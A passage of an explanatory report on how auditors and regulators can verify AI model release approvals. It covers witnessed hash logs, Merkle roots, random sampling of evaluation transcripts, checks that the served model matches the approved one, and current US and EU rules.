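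Each has an innocent explanation. Companies have to plan, and they can cancel a party or release an older model instead. TSB announced its new migration period on 29 September 2017, almost a month before its board approved the revised plan. The regulator accepted that TSB and Abarca had intended throughout to migrate only when the bank was ready, and TSB's recent postponement of an earlier date supports that view. Despite that intention, when the bank fell behind its plan, it departed from some of its testing principles to keep to the schedule, and it migrated in April 2018.

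How much it would cost to delay a launch matters more than whether anything has been booked. A refundable hotel deposit puts little pressure on a company to launch on time, while a contract with a $2 million penalty for late delivery puts on a lot. Past decisions are also informative. If the evidence ought to delay one launch in five, the chance of a company launching on the planned date twelve times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Such a run would be a reason to ask questions, but the company might have allowed generous time for testing.

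Deciding early is sometimes good practice. Suppose Corvane logs a rule in September to refuse release if the model solves more than 8 of 40 biology tasks. It has then decided how to treat the result before anyone is tempted to excuse a high score. A score of 3 needs little deliberation under this rule, but the two jailbreaks still need judgment because no rule can anticipate every attack.

Before testing starts, Corvane asks each approver to write down which results would make her refuse. It logs a hash of the statement and reveals the statement when the results arrive. An approver who wants to launch regardless can name results that will never occur, but the board will see that almost nothing would have made her refuse. Corvane also logs launch commitments as staff make them, and its customer contracts allow a delay without penalty if the approvers refuse to sign.

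### Four signatures in nine minutes

Suppose Corvane had adopted only one of these measures, the access log, and had added the head of security as a fourth approver. An investigator is examining the approval of its next model.

```
Thu 4 Mar 2027
   15:20   outside laboratory's jailbreak results arrive (file 5)
   16:00   evaluators close the bundle; timestamp
   16:03   beacon pulse used in the approval record
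   16:04   head of safety signs
   16:05   chief executive signs
   16:07   chair of the board's safety committee signs
   16:09   head of security signs

Fri 5 Mar
   09:00   planned launch
```

The investigator can be confident that nobody read all 60 pages of the finished report between 16:00 and signing, because at 238 words a minute even the last signer had time for only about three. But the approvers may have read most of the material earlier. The access log shows that the head of safety had files 1 to 4 open for five hours on Wednesday, and the hashes of those files match the ones in the final bundle. The chief executive opened nothing, though someone may have briefed him.

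The laboratory's 30-page report in File 5 takes about 90 minutes to read, but the last approver signed 49 minutes after it arrived. The approvers could have read a summary, but almost certainly not the whole report.

The late file matters more than the nine minutes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds that the company had already decided. She thinks quick signatures would follow 90% of the time if it had, and 50% of the time if careful approvers had read drafts. The signatures alone raise the probability of an early decision only to 64%. If she would expect the whole pattern, including the late file, 80% of the time after an early decision and 10% of the time from careful approvers, the probability rises to 89%. Her inputs are guesses, and another investigator could reasonably choose different ones.

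She also finds a customer contract from 22 February that promises access on 5 March, with a $2 million penalty for delay. At 14:40 on Thursday, the chief executive's assistant had written to the approvers, "Please sign as soon as the lab's file arrives." That looks bad, but the assistant might have assumed they would sign only if the results were acceptable.

If a calendar entry shows that the laboratory presented its findings to all four approvers by video from 15:25 to 16:00, they may have signed quickly because they had just heard the results. The investigator should ask the laboratory for its record of the call, and ask each approver separately what the laboratory had found and what would have stopped the launch. If there was no call and none of them can describe the jailbreak results, she can report that they approved the release without knowing the evidence. She still can't conclude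 that the decision was made on 22 February, because the chief executive might have paid the penalty if the laboratory had telephoned with bad news.

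## Checking an approval from outside the company

An auditor or regulator who arrives after a launch has to decide which of the company's records to believe. Suppose an auditor starts work at Corvane on 11 January 2027, two months after the model went live. The log has 752 entries by then. She makes six checks in a fixed order, because the later checks rely on the log and signatures, which she checks first.

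### Getting the log from witnesses

Corvane could show different versions of its log to different audiences. Suppose that the head of safety withdraws her approval on 4 January, and this is recorded as entry 731. Corvane shows that log to its board but prepares another version for the regulator, in which entry 731 is a routine test run.

```
Board:      … 730 | 731 withdrawal | … | 752   latest hash 4be19c…
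Regulator:  … 730 | 731 test run   | … | 752   latest hash c7702d…
```

Both versions of the log pass every internal check because each entry contains the correct hash of the one before it. The board and the regulator can detect the fraud only by comparing their latest hashes, which they may never do.

Witnesses make the comparison for them. A witness is an outside organisation, such as a university or a standards body, that follows the log and signs its latest hash. Every hour Corvane sends each witness the hashes of its new entries, but not the entries themselves. Starting from the last link it signed, the witness computes

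link n = H(n, link n−1, hash of entry n)

for each new entry, then signs and dates the final link. It never signs two different links for the same entry number.

Corvane has three witnesses, and the auditor accepts a log only if at least two have signed it. Two versions of the log would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With n witnesses and q required signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must cheat for two versions to pass. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three must cheat, but nobody can confirm the log while two witnesses are offline.

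The auditor should collect the signatures directly from the witnesses and get their public keys from somewhere other than Corvane, because a company that forges a log can also invent witnesses. She should also insist on signatures from the same day. Otherwise Corvane could give her a genuine but old copy that stops at entry 730, just before the withdrawal.

A rival developer would be a motivated witness, but it could infer when Corvane was testing from the timing of the entries. Corvane can hide this by sending a fixed number of hashes every hour, using dummy entries when it has too few real ones.

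If the log passes, the auditor can conclude that she has the same 752 entries as everyone else who relies on the witnesses, and that Corvane hasn't rewritten any since the witnesses signed. She can't conclude that the entries are true or that Corvane recorded everything.

### Signatures and hashes

The auditor next checks the approval in entry 619. She verifies the three signatures against keys that Corvane registered before 11 November, checks the outside timestamps, and confirms that the Merkle root in the approval, 5d3ab8…, matches the one in entry 618. She can also ask each approver to sign a fresh random number, to see whether the person named in the register still has the token.

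A pass shows that someone used the three approvers' keys on 11 November, between 10:00 and 11:12, to approve this model digest on this evidence. It doesn't show that the approvers read the evidence or that the evaluators didn't make it up.

### Drawing a random sample of evidence

If Corvane lets the auditor's own computer read the whole evidence bundle, she doesn't need a sample to find altered files. Her computer can hash 20,000 transcripts of ordinary length in about a second and compare the resulting root with the approved one. She needs a sample when Corvane will release only some of the files, or when people have to read them.

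Suppose the bundle stores its 20,000 transcripts as separate files. The auditor tells Corvane in advance that she will use the randomness beacon's pulse from 10:00 on Tuesday. When the pulse appears, both sides compute

position i = 1 + (H(pulse, i) mod 20,000)

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until they have 300 positions. Neither side can steer the draw, because Corvane fixed the order of the files in November and nobody knew the pulse before Tuesday. For each position Corvane hands over the file, its salt and the hashes that connect it to the root. The auditor counts a file that Corvane can't produce as a failure, even if Corvane blames a broken disk.

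If 1% of the files are missing or altered, the chance that all 300 draws land on good files is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad file. That chance depends much more on the share of files that are bad than on the size of the bundle, so 300 draws would do almost as well for a million files.

| Missing or altered, out of 20,000 | Chance that 300 draws find one | Draws needed for 95% |
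|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5%) | Over 99.99% | About 60 |
| 200 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 20 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,800 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 19,000 |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering, but it is nearly useless for detecting the removal of a single damning transcript. To check for such a removal, the auditor also asks for every transcript the graders flagged and every run that ended early.

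Reading the 300 transcripts at two minutes each takes ten hours, and a reader can miss errors. If 1% of the transcripts have a wrong score and she notices only half of the errors she sees, her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. The transcripts also don't show runs that Corvane left out before closing the bundle, so she has to compare the run register with the log as well.

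### The model that customers receive

Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested, so the auditor needs more access than a customer has. She picks 60 of Corvane's servers at random and hashes the files on them. The hash of the weights should still be b41f70…, as it was in November. Corvane has changed its filter and system prompt since then, so the full model digest should match the one in the latest approval. If 5% of the servers were running something else, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

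Corvane could put the right files in place before she arrives, so she also sends a few hundred prompts through ordinary customer accounts, at times Corvane doesn't know, and compares the answers with those from a copy whose hash she has checked. Small numerical differences are normal, so the comparison gives only a probability that the two models are the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a plan for outside audits of AI developers, includes a similar test based on statistical "signatures" of a model's behaviour.

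If both tests pass, the auditor can say that the sampled servers held the approved model that day, and that the accounts she used probably reached it. Corvane might still be serving a different version to one large customer, or might have done so in December.

### Approval times and missing approvals

According to the log, the approval came before 11:12 on 11 November and the release at 09:00 on the 12th. But Corvane's own software wrote the release entry, so the auditor looks for outside evidence of when the model first answered anyone, such as a customer's saved responses. If one came from the new model on 10 November, the approval was late, whatever the log shows. If none from the new model is older than the 12th, the public release probably followed the approval, but Corvane may still have decided to release the model, or used it internally, before the approval.

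The last check starts from the releases instead of the approvals, because a release without a signed approval has no entry in the log. The auditor makes her own list of releases from announcements, customer notices, invoices and Corvane's register of where it stores the weights, then looks for each release in the log.

| Release | Where the auditor found it | Approval in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch, 12 November | Corvane's announcement | 11 November |
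| Looser biology filter, 30 November | Notice to teachers | 27 November |
| Revised system prompt, 5 December | Notice to hospitals | Emergency exception on 5 December, ordinary approval on 8 December |
| Copy of the weights at a partner's data centre, 14 December | Register of stored weights | None |

The copy in the last row needs an explanation because Corvane's November approval ruled out copies for partners. It may be an encrypted backup that nobody has run, and the partner's electricity and network records could help confirm this. Even if every row had an approval, the auditor could say only that she found no unapproved release. The reliability of her list depends on her sources, and an employee who reports a secret trial may be more useful than all of them.

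### Publishing hashes without publishing secrets

Corvane can publish the Merkle root, the model digest and the log's latest hash without revealing the contents of the underlying files, because the files are salted and nobody can reverse a hash. The files include transcripts that explain how to make a pathogen, which Corvane can't publish, and the wording of its filter, which it won't publish while attackers are looking for gaps.

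Corvane can treat the approval record the same way. The November record has eleven fields. For its next approval, Corvane could hash each field with its own salt, combine the hashes into a root, and have the approvers sign that root. It could then publish ten fields in full and only the hash of the eleventh, "Reasons". Readers would see which field was missing. If a court later ordered Corvane to release the reasons, anyone could check that they matched what the approvers had signed.

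Outsiders still can't judge the quality of a test from its hash, because the hash of a careless test looks like the hash of a thorough one. They can't tell whether 40 biology tasks were enough, whether the graders were lenient, or whether the objections deserved better answers, so they have to rely on whoever saw the files. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The auditors would give the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

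In August 2026, Audrey Tang proposed making part of this evidence public later. Tang, who set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, objects that even when an inspector's tools are open source, outsiders can't confirm that the inspected system is the one they use or that the transcript is complete. Under the proposal, a developer would put a hash in each deployed model's name and make the model's answers exactly repeatable. It would record, inside secure hardware, complete transcripts of the tests reported in the model's system card. It would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be opened on a preset schedule, for example once public models are at least as capable on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the hash and rerun the tests. Before the copy is opened, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular outputs.

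The escrow is the most useful part because it sets a date on which a false safety case could come to light, which gives a company that expects this a reason to be careful now. But the disclosure may come years after any harm. Someone also has to judge when public models have caught up, and the escrow agent would hold files that thieves badly want. The proposal also doesn't identify who approved the release. It would work best alongside signed approvals, where both the approval and the escrowed copy include the same model digest.

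### What outside reviewers can see today

When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers normally receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. They can criticise the reasoning, but without timestamps they have to rely on the company's account of what evidence the executives had.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

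| Level | What auditors see | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with the model through its programming interface, some internal documents | Glaring faults. They take most company statements at face value |
| 2, moderate | Months of access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine |
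| 3, high | Years of access to every model, with authority to examine anything | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Whether the company is deceiving them in any way that matters |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described level 1 as achievable, with early pilots already done, and predicted that level 2 would become feasible by mid-year. Auditors at level 2 would read release checklists and decision records, and might report that they had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

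Cryptographic records appear only at levels 3 and 4, which the proposal describes as not yet feasible. That is fair for the ambitious versions it refers to, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, or tamper-evident logs across all its infrastructure. Evidence-bound approvals are much simpler, since they cover a few documents per release and use tools that companies already have. An auditor at level 2 could use them now to detect deliberate backdating of records, which an audit at that level would otherwise probably miss.

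### What current rules require

None of the four sets of rules most likely to apply to a large American developer requires hashes. The first is California's SB 53, which the AGORA database of AI laws and policies reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The second is New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published. The third is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The fourth is the set of commitments that six companies made to the White House in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists their deadlines.

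| Rules | Relevant records | Who gets them | Hashes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, by the time of release | The public | No |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | The public | No |
| EU Code | A Model Report with all relevant test results and the reasons for proceeding | The EU's AI Office | No |
| White House commitments | None specified | An outside auditor and a board committee | No |

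SB 53 comes closer to requiring evidence-bound approvals than the table suggests. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that the company's commitments in that framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Corvane wrote in its framework that it releases no model without an evidence-bound approval, releasing one without that approval would break California law.

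The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A signed approval with outside timestamps would help the state disprove a false claim that "the committee reviewed the final results", or help an honest company support a true one. Developers may redact what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions where they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the text it produces in year four matches what it redacted. Printing a salted hash beside each redaction would make this possible to check for almost no money.

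New York's act copies most of this, including the five-year rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A rule that developers file the Merkle root of their test results before each release seems to fit that wording, although nobody has tested that reading.

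The EU Code requires the most detail. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the Office judges that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay.

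The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of the transcripts were bad, five samples would include a bad one less than 5% of the time, and 25 samples, from five evaluations, only 22% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 300 would be a sensible request. But the company draws the samples, and the Office can't tell whether it drew them at random or picked the most innocuous transcripts. Having the company file a Merkle root of all the transcripts before a beacon pulse, and using the pulse to select the samples, would remove that doubt.

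Signatories must keep their documentation of evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in managing risk, but the Code sets no period for these, and companies may compile the information when the AI Office asks for it. This is convenient for companies but makes the records weak evidence, because someone who assembles a file after a request can describe what they wish had happened instead of what did. The Code's reasoning about serious incidents applies to approvals too. Its recital on incidents says companies should document information beforehand, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one.

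Under the White House commitments, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each will also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord the companies signed in September. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December could still write access to approval records into the contract, and a board committee could ask at its first meeting for the list of releases without approvals, both of which would be much harder to arrange after an incident.

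Illinois is the American state most likely to create steady demand for such records. A law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI companies to have independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) describes these as audits of the companies' safety practices. An annual auditor has to reconstruct decisions up to a year old, which is difficult with editable files but fairly easy with a witnessed log.

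*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach shared by California's SB 53 and the laws it inspired in New York and Illinois. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Hashes would help with verification, but someone would still have to employ people to read the files.

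### Cost

Nearly all of the cost is staff time. Computing adds little, since a million transcripts of 2,000 tokens take up roughly eight gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the six checks take two auditors two weeks, or 160 hours in total, at $300 an hour, they cost $48,000 per audited release. That is about 0.01% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large in California. Building the log and the release gate would cost Corvane more than that in engineering time.

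The objection to the expense is stronger for small developers and for anyone who would have to audit forty changes a quarter. To limit the work, an auditor can check every major launch and a random sample of minor changes. The EU Code already lets small companies give less detail in their Model Reports. Brundage and colleagues accept that higher levels of assurance cost more, and argue that a lower level may be enough where mistakes would do less harm. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than the expense, since their proposal lists expanding the supply of auditors without lowering their quality among its most urgent challenges.

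### Legal exposure

Company lawyers will worry that a permanent record of staff doubts will help anyone who sues. If an evaluator writes "I would not release this model" and the model later harms someone, the plaintiff's lawyers will quote that sentence in court. Staff who know this may write less, and the record could end up less informative than today's emails.

The log holds hashes, not documents, so the documents can follow an ordinary retention schedule. Once the legal period has passed, Corvane can delete a file and its salt, leaving a hash that nobody can connect to any text. The deletion stays visible, so Corvane should log the reason. A lawsuit would suspend the schedule, as it does for email.

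A record can also protect the people in it. An approver who answered a colleague's objection before the launch by citing a particular test is in a better position than one who can't show she considered it. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith favours companies that can prove what they knew at the time. According to Kodama and Chen, the law also protects California staff responsible for assessing risk from retaliation when they report serious dangers, and requires companies to give them an anonymous internal channel.

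These replies don't fully answer the objection, because an employee can be safe from dismissal and still dread being quoted. Regulators could help by announcing that they won't treat a recorded dissent as proof that a release was wrong. The EU Code recognises that a serious incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this principle doesn't extend to dissent and wouldn't bind a court hearing a private claim. Some loss of candour seems likely, and companies should watch for it by comparing what evaluators write with what they tell the independent board member in private.

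### False confidence

A valid signature can also reassure people more than it should. Customers may take "cryptographically verified approval" to mean that the model is safe, and a tired auditor may stop once every check has passed. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing in general could become "a checkbox exercise". They propose a body to oversee the auditors, and want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. A model digest makes this easy to detect, because it changes whenever the model does.

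Auditors can reduce the danger by never reporting a single overall pass. Corvane's auditor might instead write:

"Three registered keys signed an approval of this model on 11 November, after the test results were final. We checked 300 of 20,000 transcripts and found none missing or altered. We found one copy of the weights without an approval. We did not assess whether the tests were adequate or whether the approvers had read the results."
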